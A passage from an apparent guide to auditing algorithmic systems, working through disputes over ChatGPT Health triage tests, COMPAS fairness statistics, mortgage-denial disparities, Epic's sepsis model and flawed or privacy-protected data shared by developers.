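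In the March replication, models had recommended the emergency department in their own words and then lost marks because of the letters. The Mount Sinai team quotes ten of the explanations that ChatGPT Health wrote beside its letters, and they fit the C that it chose. For example, it told the asthma patient that speaking in full sentences was reassuring and that the problem needed prompt evaluation. However, the team selected these quotations, and the chatbot wrote them under instructions to pick a letter. With little extra work, a reanalysis could hide the letters and ask doctors what ChatGPT Health told the patient to do in each of the 33 explanations.

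OpenAI's main point is still untested. In the replication, 60% of the free answers made seeking more urgent care conditional on something the model did not know, and 37% asked the patient a direct question, but the experiment ended before the patient could reply. Fraile Navarro and colleagues call a test with scripted replies the most important experiment missing from this research, including their own.

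OpenAI does not appear to have published a retest of the 60 vignettes, and the Mount Sinai team does not seem to have replied publicly to the replication. Medical Economics reported in March that the team planned to test updated versions. OpenAI has since reported better results for newer models on its own health evaluations, including HealthBench, which use realistic conversations and scoring rules written by physicians. Those tests are closer to ordinary use than requiring the model to answer with a letter, but we can't tell from a higher score on them what the product would now say to the asthma patient.

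### How to test an objection about realism

"Nobody uses it that way" is too vague to test. The developer should say which feature of the test was unrealistic and what real users do instead, so the auditor can build a retest around that feature. OpenAI's reply did this reasonably well when it named follow-up questions.

The retest should change one feature at a time and keep the facts fixed. If a rewritten message sounds more natural but omits the patient's oxygen level, a worse answer may be due to the missing number. Someone with medical training should compare each rewrite with the original before anyone sends it. When the developer objects to two features, such as the wording and the answer format, the retest should include all four combinations of the original and changed versions, because the effect of changing both features can differ from the sum of their separate effects.

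To test follow-up questions, the auditor can write the patient's replies in advance. For the DKA patient, the script might include a glucose of 320, no ketone strips in the house and no vomiting. The tester gives each fact only if the chatbot asks for it, then records the final recommendation. Scoring the first answer separately is also worthwhile, since some real users will never send a second message.

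Auditors should design the scoring as carefully as the questions. A four-letter scale that jumps from "within 24 to 48 hours" to "now" has no option for "today", which the models often advised. Adding that option before the test would have prevented much of the confusion. Several experts who don't know which format or product they are grading should score at least a sample of the answers, and auditors should report how often the experts disagreed. The experts should also judge whether a patient who followed the advice would get care in time, because a single letter can't represent a conditional plan.

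Finally, someone has to run the retest on the disputed product. Testing all 16 variants of each of the four emergency vignettes in all four formats would take 256 messages, about a quarter of the original study. A larger set of different emergencies would be more useful, for the same reasons that the original 64 answers were so uncertain. The product has also changed since the original study, and on 23 July OpenAI began offering its health features to all adult users in the US. Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI Launches Health In ChatGPT* reports that more than 70% of early testers' health conversations took place outside the dedicated health space, so the company now lets health information carry over into ordinary chats. A retest that aims to reflect real use should therefore present the same cases to ordinary ChatGPT too.

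## Check whether the two sides use the same measure

Two sides can agree on the product, its settings and how people use it, calculate correctly from the same data, and still reach opposite conclusions because they use different measures. Sometimes they define the failure differently, as when Thomson Reuters counted only fabrications as hallucinations. In the dispute over the risk score COMPAS, the two sides divided the same counts by different totals.

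COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. US courts use it in decisions about bail, sentencing and parole. In May 2016, *Machine Bias*, an investigation by the non-profit newsroom ProPublica, reported that the score was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe, which sells COMPAS, replied that the score was equally accurate for Black and white defendants.

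### What ProPublica counted

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* is based on public records rather than queries to COMPAS. The reporters requested records from the sheriff's office in Broward County, Florida, and received the scores of 18,610 people assessed in 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 scored before trial and used names and dates of birth to match them with county court records. When they checked 400 cases at random, 3.75% had errors.

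The reporters counted people as reoffending if they were arrested for a new crime within two years, the period that Northpointe's own guide gives for the score. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and Northpointe labels 1 to 4 low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. ProPublica combined medium and high into "higher risk", which put the threshold at 5. These are its counts for the two largest groups:

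| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher risk, reoffended | 1,369 | 505 |
| Higher risk, did not reoffend | 805 | 349 |
| Low risk, reoffended | 532 | 461 |
| Low risk, did not reoffend | 990 | 1,139 |

ProPublica grouped defendants by whether they later reoffended, then compared how COMPAS had rated them. Among those who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 805 of 1,795 Black defendants and 349 of 1,488 white defendants as higher risk, giving false positive rates of 45% and 23%. The false negative rate was higher for white defendants, with 48% of white reoffenders rated as low risk compared with 28% of Black reoffenders.

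### Northpointe's answer

Northpointe looked at how often people with a given rating went on to reoffend. Among those COMPAS rated as higher risk, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended. This share is the positive predictive value (PPV), the proportion of positive predictions that turn out to be correct. The company concluded that a higher-risk rating meant about the same thing for both groups. Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* accuses the reporters of choosing statistics that ignored the groups' different base rates, meaning the share of each group that reoffends.

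A related property is calibration, which means that people with the same score reoffend at the same rate regardless of group. For COMPAS, Black and white defendants who score 7 would be equally likely to reoffend, and likewise for every other score. A calibrated score can still have unequal PPVs, because one group's flagged members may mostly score 9 or 10 while the other's mostly score 5 or 6.

The 4-point difference in PPV is about as large as its margin of error. If the difference is real, white defendants rated as higher risk were slightly less likely to reoffend than Black defendants with the same rating. Any bias on Northpointe's measure would therefore be against white defendants.

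The denominators are easy to mix up, and ProPublica did so itself. Its plain-language reply to Northpointe said that COMPAS had misclassified 45% of "black, higher risk defendants" and 23% of comparable white ones. Those are percentages of the defendants who did not reoffend. Of the defendants rated as higher risk, 37% of Black and 41% of white defendants did not reoffend, so the mistaken wording reverses the gap. The original methods page (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016) also gave 59% and 63% as the rates at which COMPAS made mistakes, but they are the rates at which its higher-risk ratings were right. The current version corrects this.

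### Why both sets of figures can be right

An identity links the two sides' measures for any system that sorts people into flagged and unflagged. If a group's base rate of reoffending is *p* and the system's false negative rate is FNR, the system flags a share 1 − FNR of the reoffenders. Correctly flagged people therefore make up *p*(1 − FNR) of the whole group.

A share PPV of all flags is correct, so there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags for every correct one. Wrong flags therefore make up *p*(1 − FNR)(1 − PPV)/PPV of the group. The false positive rate (FPR) counts them only against people who don't reoffend, who are a share 1 − *p* of the group. Dividing by that share gives:

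FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

With the rounded Broward figures, this becomes:

- Black defendants: 0.51/0.49 × 0.37/0.63 × 0.72 = 0.44
- White defendants: 0.39/0.61 × 0.41/0.59 × 0.52 = 0.23

The exact counts give 45% and 23%, which are ProPublica's numbers. The calculation uses Northpointe's positive predictive values, so neither set of figures can refute the other.

The identity comes from Chouldechova's *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), which used it to show that the conflict was unavoidable. If two groups have the same PPV and the same false negative rate, only *p*/(1 − *p*) can still differ in the formula. The group with the higher base rate must then have the higher false positive rate, except in extreme cases such as a system that never flags anyone wrongly.

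Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result that does not depend on a threshold. They considered three conditions:

- The scores are calibrated within each group, so that 60% of the people given a 60% risk do reoffend.
- People who don't reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
- People who reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

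A score can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. It can come close to meeting all three only if one of those conditions nearly holds. The theorem covers any method of assigning scores, so a judge who estimates risks without software faces the same conflict.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem shows that Northpointe could not have met both sides' standards by improving its formula, short of perfect prediction, but not that the gap in false positive rates had to be as wide as it was. In the Broward data, the difference in base rates alone would have made the Black false positive rate 63% higher than the white one. It was 91% higher, mainly because COMPAS also flagged a larger share of Black reoffenders than of white ones.

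The theorem also does not establish which standard is better, and Kleinberg and colleagues state that they do not intend to recommend one. The argument for calibration is that a judge knows the score but not whether the defendant will reoffend. If a 7 meant a higher risk for one race than for the other, the judge would have a reason to interpret the score differently by race. The argument for equal error rates is that, among defendants who will not reoffend, Black defendants have done nothing to deserve a higher chance of a bad rating than white defendants. The statistician Andrew Gelman told ProPublica that such a system might be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective but biased from a defendant's.

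How much harm an error does depends on what the score is used for. Chouldechova shows that if a higher-risk rating brings a fixed extra penalty, the average difference in penalty between Black and white non-reoffenders is that penalty times the gap in their false positive rates. If the penalty is 30 more days in jail and the gap is 21 percentage points, Black defendants who would not have reoffended spend on average about six more days in jail than their white counterparts. If the rating instead gives people a place in a treatment programme, a false positive does much less harm, and the 48% of white reoffenders rated as low risk may have the stronger complaint.

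Equalising the error rates also has drawbacks. Chouldechova calculates that if COMPAS kept the white group's PPV for both groups and lowered the Black false positive rate to match the white one, it would miss about 70% of Black reoffenders instead of 28%. Setting different thresholds for the two groups could balance the errors better, and Chouldechova thinks unequal PPVs may sometimes be the best option. But two people with the same score could then get different ratings because of their race.

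The base rates are uncertain because they measure arrests rather than crimes. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19% of property crimes. If police are more likely to catch Black offenders than white ones, the true base rates are closer together than 51% and 39%, and some of the people counted as false positives or true negatives did reoffend. Every measure in the dispute would then change, including Northpointe's, but the Broward data can't show by how much.

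Anyone judging a dispute like this should ask for the four counts for each group, as in the first table above, because they are enough to calculate both sides' measures. A party that publishes only its preferred percentage makes that check harder. If all the percentages follow from the same counts, the remaining disagreement is about which mistakes matter most, which another test won't settle.

### The factual objections

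Much of the dispute was still about facts. In a 37-page critique, Northpointe objected, among other things, that treating medium scores as higher risk inflated the false positive rates. In a point-by-point reply, ProPublica answered that, according to Northpointe's guide, medium and high scores both "garner more interest from supervision agencies". ProPublica had also tried counting only high scores as higher risk, and found false positive rates of 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants.

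ProPublica called this disparity "starker". The ratio did rise, from about two to about three, but the difference shrank from 21 percentage points to 11. The threshold affects the rates, as Northpointe argued, but ProPublica was right that its choice of threshold didn't create the gap. Chouldechova also found unequal error rates across the range of possible thresholds.

ProPublica's answer about base rates was weaker. It cited the likelihood ratio, which measures how much a higher-risk rating raises the odds that someone will reoffend. The ratio was 1.61 for Black defendants and 2.23 for white defendants, so ProPublica concluded that a white defendant with a higher score was more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with one. But in its own table, 59% of white defendants with higher scores reoffended, compared with 63% of Black defendants. The rating raised the odds more for white defendants,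 but they started from a lower base rate.

ProPublica conceded one data error, but neither side noticed a much larger one. Four of the 10,985 defendants in ProPublica's analysis of violent reoffending had overlapping time periods, and ProPublica said removing them would not change the results.

### The error in the two-year data

Barenstein, an economist at the US Federal Trade Commission who did this work independently, found it three years later by plotting the dates on which defendants had been scored. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) reports that everyone in the two-year data scored after 1 April 2014 was a reoffender.

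ProPublica's records ended on 1 April 2016, so nobody scored after 1 April 2014 had been observed for two full years. ProPublica correctly removed the people in this group who had not reoffended but kept the 998 who had. This raised the overall reoffending rate from 36% to 45%.

| | Black, original | Black, corrected | White, original | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
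| PPV | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 45% | 23% | 23% |

The false positive rates did not change, because they are calculated only from people who did not reoffend, and all 998 extra people had reoffended. COMPAS had rated about the same share of the extra reoffenders as low risk, so the false negative rates hardly changed either, and ProPublica's main finding still held.

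The error distorted Northpointe's measure more. The company had used ProPublica's files without spotting the problem, so its PPVs were too high. After the correction, nearly half of all people rated higher risk did not reoffend, compared with 39% before. The PPV gap between the groups also grew to about 6 points, more than chance would easily explain, so a higher-risk rating meant only roughly the same thing for both groups.

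ProPublica's secondary claim that COMPAS underestimated white defendants' risk does not hold under Barenstein's figures. ProPublica reported that COMPAS rated 35% of white defendants as higher risk and that 39% reoffended. Barenstein's figures imply about 32% and 30%, so the shortfall disappears. For Black defendants, the excess grows: ProPublica reported that 59% were rated as higher risk and 51% reoffended, while Barenstein's figures imply about 57% and 43%.

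### The argument about age

Besides error rates, ProPublica reported that Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher score, even after accounting for earlier crimes, later reoffending, age and sex. This figure came from a logistic regression, a statistical model that estimates how each factor changes the odds of an outcome while holding the others fixed.

ProPublica's headline figure of 45% applies to one type of defendant and is not an average for all defendants. The published coefficients imply that a white man aged 25 to 45 with no earlier crimes, a felony charge and no later arrest has an 18% chance of a higher-risk rating. A Black man who is otherwise the same has a 26% chance, which is 45% higher. For someone whose other characteristics already gave him an 80% chance, the same coefficient would raise it to only 87%.

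In *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) objected to how the model handled age. Northpointe's guide describes the score as a weighted sum in which each additional year of age lowers the result by the same amount. The researchers plotted the raw scores against age and looked at the lowest score at each age, which should belong to people with no criminal history and few other risk factors. If the guide were right, these points would form a straight line, but they formed a curve that fell fastest among the young.

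ProPublica sorted everyone into three age bands: under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45, so its model treated a 25-year-old like a 45-year-old. In Rudin and colleagues' reconstruction, more than half of the score's drop between ages 20 and 60 occurs between 25 and 45. Race and age are correlated in the Broward data, so if Black defendants are younger than white defendants within a band, an effect of age can appear in the model as an effect of race.

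This is a good objection to the 45% figure. Rudin and colleagues go further and suggest that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history. They found that after they subtracted the age effect, adding race barely improved their predictions of the rest of the score. In their simplest model, the typical error fell from 0.573 to 0.562. But if race were split into just two groups, even that improvement would imply an average gap between them of at least 0.2 points on the raw scale, about the difference that four years of age make for a young defendant.

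Such a gap could come from questions about work, education and drug use, which the researchers believe are strongly correlated with race. They had none of the 22 answers on those subjects, and missing variables like these limit any outside reconstruction. They acknowledge that only the company can verify their hypotheses. In Chouldechova's separate regression, which used age in years instead of bands, the odds of a higher-risk rating among people who did not reoffend were still 1.72 times as high for Black defendants. But that regression assumed a straight-line effect of age, so the objection applies to it too, though less strongly.

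None of this changes the 45% and 23% false positive rates, which are calculated from counts, without any assumption about age. Rudin and colleagues found that a simple model based only on age is as "unfair" as COMPAS by ProPublica's standard. Error rates can therefore be unequal even if a formula never uses race, and the rates alone don't show what caused the difference.

Northpointe's Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza responded that the researchers had mistaken an informal description in a practitioners' guide for a full technical specification. Rudin and colleagues replied in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020) that the description was an equation, and that Northpointe now seemed to be confirming that the effect of age was not linear. The researchers had the stronger argument, since outsiders can only work from what a company publishes.

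Northpointe was more helpful on another point, where its knowledge of its own system improved the researchers' work. It said that COMPAS counts earlier arrests, while the researchers had counted charges. They redid part of the analysis with arrests and got a somewhat clearer pattern. The researchers also had to correct their own account of ProPublica's method. The 2018 preprint by Rudin and colleagues said that ProPublica had assumed a straight-line effect of age, but ProPublica had used age bands. The published version dropped that description.

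All these corrections were possible because ProPublica had released its data and code. Northpointe used the files for its defence, Chouldechova for the theorem's worked example, and Barenstein to find the 998 extra people. *The Biased Algorithm* (2019) used the files to study Hispanic defendants, who had received little attention in the original argument. Rudin and colleagues call ProPublica's analysis flawed and say they could find the flaws only because of the release. Northpointe has not released the calculations behind the score. Just before ProPublica published, Northpointe gave it the basics of the formula but withheld the details as proprietary.

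### What happened to COMPAS

Courts continued to use COMPAS after the investigation. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected a challenge from a defendant named Loomis, reasoning that judges could disregard the score. Reports that give a judge a COMPAS score must include a written warning about its limitations, including that the company does not disclose how it weights the factors. In 2020 Rudin and colleagues described COMPAS as in use throughout the US justice system.

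Northpointe, which now does business as equivant, has continued to contest outside studies. In January 2018, a study in *Science Advances* described COMPAS as using 137 inputs. Equivant objected in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that most of these items assess a person's needs and do not go into the risk score. In 2020, the company told Rudin and colleagues that agencies using its tools already had full access to the variables and scoring logic. The researchers replied that defendants did not have this access, but they welcomed the company's efforts to make the model public under a patent.

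In April 2024 the company still stated on its website that it "unequivocally rejects" ProPublica's conclusion of racial bias, and that its general and violent risk scales are equally accurate for Black and white people.

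## Weigh the developer's unpublished data

Developers often answer an audit by saying that their own data contradicts it, as Thomson Reuters did when it cited 90% accuracy from tests it had not published. This may mean that the auditor lacked an important variable, such as credit scores in a study of mortgage lending, or that the developer has a better result but won't show it. Outsiders can often estimate how much a missing variable could explain without seeing it. A withheld result is harder to judge because they don't know how the developer got it.

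### How much a missing variable can explain

Suppose an auditor studies a bank's mortgage decisions by comparing applicants from groups A and B who have similar incomes, debts and loans. The denial rate is 8 percentage points higher for group B. The bank replies that the auditor didn't have the applicants' credit scores.

The bank is alleging omitted-variable bias, an error that arises when an analysis leaves out something that affects the outcome and also differs between the groups. If the bank ignored credit scores, or if the two groups had the same scores, leaving them out would not distort the gap. Otherwise, the part of the gap that the missing variable explains is a product of two numbers:

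explained gap = difference between the groups in the missing variable × its effect on the outcome

Suppose that among otherwise similar applicants, group B's scores are 50 points lower on average, and that every 10 points of credit score changes the chance of denial by 0.8 percentage points. Then:

explained gap = (50 ÷ 10) × 0.8 = 4 points

The missing scores explain 4 of the 8 points. The bank was right that the auditor's figure was too high, but its own data leaves the other 4 points unexplained.

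Both inputs have to come from applicants who are alike in everything the auditor measured. If the groups' scores differ by 70 points overall but by 50 among people with the same income and debts, the critic should use 50. Using 70 would attribute 5.6 points to the missing scores, including 1.6 that the auditor's other controls had already removed.

An auditor can use the same formula before anyone releases the data. At 0.8 points of denial per 10 points of score, the groups' scores would have to differ by 100 points to explain the whole gap. If published statistics suggest a difference nearer 50, scores would explain only about half the gap, and the rest of the finding would stand. A missing variable can also make an auditor understate a gap, as would happen here if group B had the better scores.

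### The Markup's mortgage analysis

US mortgage lenders raised this objection in 2021. Like a developer facing an outside audit, they had made the decisions and held the full records.

Martinez (2021), in *How We Investigated Racial Disparities in Federal Mortgage Data*, explains how the non-profit newsroom The Markup studied 2.4 million home loan applications, using reports that lenders must file under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act. When Martinez published a similar analysis in 2018, the industry objected that it lacked credit scores, the ratio of an applicant's debt payments to income, and the ratio of the loan to the property's value. The government began publishing the two ratios in 2019, and The Markup included them in a model with 17 variables. Lenders were still 1.8 times as likely to deny Black applicants as similar white ones.

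The 1.8 figure is a ratio of odds. If lenders deny 8% of white applicants, this means they deny 13.5% of similar Black applicants. That rate is 1.7 times as high, a difference of 5.5 percentage points.

The Markup's analysis still lacked one variable, applicants' credit scores. In *MBA Statement on The Markup's 'Flawed Analysis' of Mortgage Lending*, the Mortgage Bankers Association objected that the newsroom had ignored credit scores and credit history, and said that regulators do not treat disparities in the mortgage data alone as a test of fair lending. The Markup could not have included the scores because the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency to which lenders report them, withholds them from the public to protect applicants' privacy.

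Even so, readers could partly judge the objection from the published figures. For the most common type of conventional loan, the median credit score of Black applicants was 35 points below that of white applicants. Lenders cited credit history in 33% of denials of Black applicants and 21% of denials of white applicants, so it probably explained part of the gap. But Martinez reports that the CFPB, which had the scores, had found higher denial rates for people of colour even among applicants with the same score.

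### What happened when economists added the scores

Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024), in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, used the confidential version of the same federal data. All three worked in the Federal Reserve system. Their data covered home purchases and refinancing in 2018 and 2019, and they added controls in stages:

| Controls, each row adding to the one above | Black-white gap in denial rates |
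|---|---|
| None | 11.6 points |
| Place and month, income, loan amount, co-applicant | 8.4 points |
| Credit score | 5.0 points |
| Debt-to-income and loan-to-value ratios | 3.2 points |
| Which lender decided | 2.7 points |

Adding credit scores cut the gap by 3.4 points, so the industry's objection was a good one. Scores could have changed The Markup's result by a different amount, because The Markup had already controlled for the two ratios, and people with low scores often have high debts too. Measuring that effect would require adding the scores last in the table.

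The economists' main estimate covers nearly 9 million applications that lenders had put through one of three automated underwriting systems. These programs, which belong to government-related mortgage schemes, don't consider race when they recommend whether to approve a loan. In this sample, the gap was 9.1 points before any controls, 4.3 after controlling for the program's recommendation, and 2.0 after all controls.

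The 2-point gap and the "1.8 times as likely" figure use different measures, so they can't be compared directly. The economists' result that best matches The Markup's sample is for conventional home-purchase loans below the size limit for government-backed programmes. For these loans, the remaining gap was 1.5 points, and lenders denied 5.1% of all applicants. If they denied 5% of white applicants, they would deny 6.5% of similar Black applicants, a rate 1.3 times as high. The better data therefore greatly reduced the disparity The Markup had found but did not eliminate it.

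The industry had also complained that The Markup left out loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration, which are designed for people with lower credit scores and small deposits. Leaving them out did not create the gap either, because Bhutta and colleagues found a remaining gap of 2.3 percentage points among those loans, with an average denial rate of 10%.

### What remains disputed

Bhutta and colleagues, who published the study in the *Journal of Finance* in 2025, think even 2 points overstates how often lenders treat Black applicants worse because of their race. Even after the economists applied all their controls, the underwriting programs were 1.5 points less likely to recommend Black applicants. The programs can't take race into account, so the applicants must have differed in something the economists could not see, such as savings.

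They then compared lenders by how strict they were with white applicants. The unexplained gap for Black applicants was 3.8 points among the strictest third of lenders and 0.7 among the most lenient third. This fits their view that strict lenders apply tough standards on savings or job history to everyone, and that more Black applicants fall short. Stricter lenders' loans also performed better, which suggests that the standards served some purpose. However, strict lenders also have more borderline cases in which bias could affect the decision, so the pattern doesn't rule out bias.

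Many lenders attributed the unexplained denials to incomplete applications or information they could not verify, but these reasons don't rule out unequal treatment. In a survey of people who got a mortgage, Black borrowers were nearly 10 percentage points more likely than similar white borrowers to have had to redo paperwork because of processing delays. The economists acknowledge that if lenders give Black applicants less help with their paperwork, an incomplete application may itself be a result of unequal treatment.

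People can also disagree about whether to control for credit scores. Discrimination at work can make someone fall behind on debts and lower their score, and *How Costly is Noise?* (Blattner and Nelson, 2021) raises the concern that credit scores may contribute to disparities. Controlling for scores is right for the question Bhutta and colleagues asked, which was only whether lenders treat applicants with the same risk factors differently. Somebody who wants to know why fewer Black families own homes should look at the whole 9.1 points.

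Finally, an average across the industry can't show whether a particular company discriminated. The Markup had named seven lenders that were at least twice as likely to deny Black or Latino applicants, or both. At least ten of the 100 largest lenders in the confidential data had unexplained gaps of 4 points or more, but the economists did not name them.

In October 2021, well before the economists' study, federal officials cited the investigation when they announced a new campaign against mortgage discrimination, according to *Markup Investigation Cited by Officials in Announcing New Mortgage Discrimination Enforcement* (2021). This was a reasonable use of an audit with a missing variable, because regulators could get the missing data and so could treat the finding as a reason to look more closely, not as proof.

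### What two lenders said about their own analyses

Two of the seven lenders pointed out the missing scores and also cited their own analyses. Fairway Independent Mortgage Corporation told The Markup that its analysis, which controlled for credit and loan characteristics, had found no statistically significant disparities. Movement Mortgage said its analysis did not show that it was twice as likely to deny Black and Latino applicants. Neither reply, as Martinez reports it, gave any figures from the analysis.

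Movement's wording leaves a lot of room. A lender that denied Black applicants 1.8 times as often could truthfully say the same thing.

The value of Fairway's statement depends on how many applications it analysed together. The Markup found that the odds of denial at Fairway were 2.1 times as high for Black applicants, which is a gap of about 7 percentage points if the lender denies 8% of white applicants. An analysis of all 2,014 of Fairway's Black applicants in The Markup's data would have a margin of error of little more than 1 point, so if Fairway ran one and found nothing significant, credit factors must explain most of the gap. But if the company analysed each branch separately, with perhaps 50 Black applicants at a time, the margin would be about 8 points, and it could miss a 7-point gap at every branch.

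### The Epic sepsis model

A dispute over a hospital algorithm better shows how far to trust a developer's own figures, because outsiders eventually checked them. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that can kill within days, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, whose software keeps the records at more than half of US hospitals and health systems, sells a model that scores each patient's risk of developing sepsis. According to *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* in Healthcare Innovation, Epic built the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters from 2013 to 2015.

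Epic told customers that the model had an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Random guessing would get 0.5, and a perfect model would get 1.

In June 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an independent check of a sepsis prediction model in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, using nearly 40,000 hospitalisations at the university's medical centre in 2018 and 2019. The university's press release, *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, reports an AUC of 0.63. The model's sensitivity, the share of sepsis patients it flagged, was 33%. It sent alerts for nearly one patient in five, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis.

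The study had 2,552 sepsis patients, so these rates imply that about 7,000 patients had alerts and roughly 840 of them had sepsis. Only 183 of those 840 had not received antibiotics by three hours after the onset of sepsis.

### Why Epic's figure was higher

Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that the two sides defined sepsis and its onset differently. Epic used billing codes to identify patients with sepsis and counted its onset from when a doctor intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one US health authorities use, and ignored any score that flagged a patient only after a doctor had intervened.

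A later Michigan study shows how much the timing matters. *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024), the university's account, describes an analysis of 77,000 adults in its hospitals. The model identified high-risk patients correctly 87% of the time when the researchers counted scores from the whole hospital stay, according to *Accuracy of Epic's sepsis model faces scrutiny* in Becker's Hospital Review. The figure fell to 62% when they used only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53%, barely better than chance, when they used only scores from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture.

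All three figures describe the same model in the same hospitals. The old model used antibiotic orders as an input, so its score could rise because a doctor already suspected sepsis. A developer will get a higher figure by including those late scores, but a hospital buys the model to warn doctors about sepsis they have not yet noticed.

Epic objected to the 2021 study, according to the Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*. The company said the researchers had not calibrated the model for their own patients, had defined sepsis differently and had failed to mention two published studies of the product.

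The objection about calibration is only partly relevant. Choosing a different threshold changes how many patients the model flags, and therefore the 33% and the 12%. But it doesn't change the order in which the model ranks patients, so it can't change the AUC of 0.63. Retraining the model on local patients could change the AUC, but version 1 used the same fixed weights everywhere.

Epic was right that its definition differed, as Singh himself had said. It also had a point about other studies, because Michigan's result was not typical of every hospital. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests of the old model with AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83. Another Michigan release, *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, describes a study in which the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer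 patients and more patients with several illnesses. Some hospitals could therefore achieve results in Epic's range, but a hospital could not assume that it would.

### The redesigned model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that Epic switched to Sepsis-3, a widely accepted clinical definition, and that hospitals now train the model on their own patients. Both changes address criticisms of the first version. A spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review, in *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, that Sepsis-3 had not existed when the company developed the original. Experts published the definition in 2016, after the period Epic's data covered but two years before Epic released the first version.

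Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version of Epic's sepsis model on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. They found AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old model at the same systems. This time the results supported Epic's own figure of 0.83 to 0.86, which the company had not published. The paper's source for that figure is a Microsoft Teams meeting with two Epic employees.

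A hospital needs to know much more than the AUC, even if the AUC is accurate. When the researchers set the threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 74% to 87% of flagged patients did not have sepsis. On Epic's advice, they excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis within an hour of arriving and before a blood count was available. This removed 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. If the excluded patients count as missed, the model caught about 42% of cases there instead of 60%.

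The old findings also stayed relevant after the redesign. As of August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version.

### When the developer's data is wrong

Epic's first figure measured something other than what mattered to hospitals, but nobody showed that the data behind it was faulty. Privileged data can also contain plain errors. In 2018 Facebook agreed to share data with academics through the Social Science One programme so they could study the platform's effects on elections and democracy. The New York Times reported in September 2021 that the data covered only about half of US users, although Facebook had told the researchers it covered all of them.

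The missing half were people whose political leanings Facebook could not work out from their activity. A researcher using the data would probably have overestimated how much attention Americans gave to political news. The enormous sample did not prevent this, because more data from the same half of users would have repeated the error.

Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino discovered the error by comparing the dataset with a report on popular posts that Facebook published in August 2021. Facebook apologised and blamed a technical mistake. Giglietto could make the comparison only because the company had released two sets of figures that should have agreed. Anyone who receives a developer's data should look for a second source to check it against, such as a public report, a regulator's statistics or a small sample from volunteers.

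### How privacy protection can distort shared data

A developer that agrees to share data may first remove some of it, add noise or replace it with artificial records, usually to protect people's privacy. In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) simulated how these changes affect an audit. They trained models on two real datasets, one about 25,835 people on parole in Georgia and the other about the health insurance of 221,702 people in New York. They measured the gap between racial groups using the full audit data, then checked how often an auditor with worse data would get a result within the 95% confidence interval of that measurement.

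| What the auditor received | What happened to the measured gap |
|---|---|
| Group totals from the full data, with moderate random noise | All estimates fell within the full audit's interval |
| A random 30% of the individual records | 68% fell within it |
| Records with 1% of key values missing for the disadvantaged group | About 72% fell within it |
| Artificial ("synthetic") records | No more than 8% fell within it |

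The totals were counts of right and wrong predictions for each group, like the four counts that settled much of the arithmetic in the COMPAS dispute. The noise came from differential privacy, which adds random amounts to published figures so that nobody can tell whether a particular person is in the data. The noise did little harm unless it was extreme or the sample was small, so aggregated data can be good evidence for a simple comparison between groups. Zaccour and colleagues mention a Dutch investigation of a childcare benefit algorithm that relied only on such counts, and the counts later served as evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings. But an auditor with only totals can't look for the cause of a gap or compare groups that the developer did not count separately.

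Small samples were a bigger problem. When the true gap was 7 points, the wrong group appeared to be disadvantaged by the model in more than 10% of samples of 1,000 people and 25% of samples of 500. An auditor can at least see that a sample is small and report a margin of error.

Missing variables are more dangerous because the auditor may not know about them. An audit run on records that lacked one of the model's most important inputs could be badly wrong. When the model had a large racial gap, the missing inputs made the gap look smaller. Removing unimportant inputs did less damage up to a point, but the results for the insurance model became unreliable once two or three were missing.

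Synthetic records, which a program generates to resemble real people's data without copying anyone's, were the worst option. They made real gaps between groups look smaller, and one generating program made the groups look equal however large the true gap was. A developer could offer such a dataset in good faith, and an auditor who trusted it would report that a biased system was fair.

These simulations tested yes-or-no predictions on two datasets, so the exact percentages won't carry over to other systems. They also assumed that the developer degraded the data honestly and did not choose which records to leave out.

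### Questions to ask about an unpublished figure

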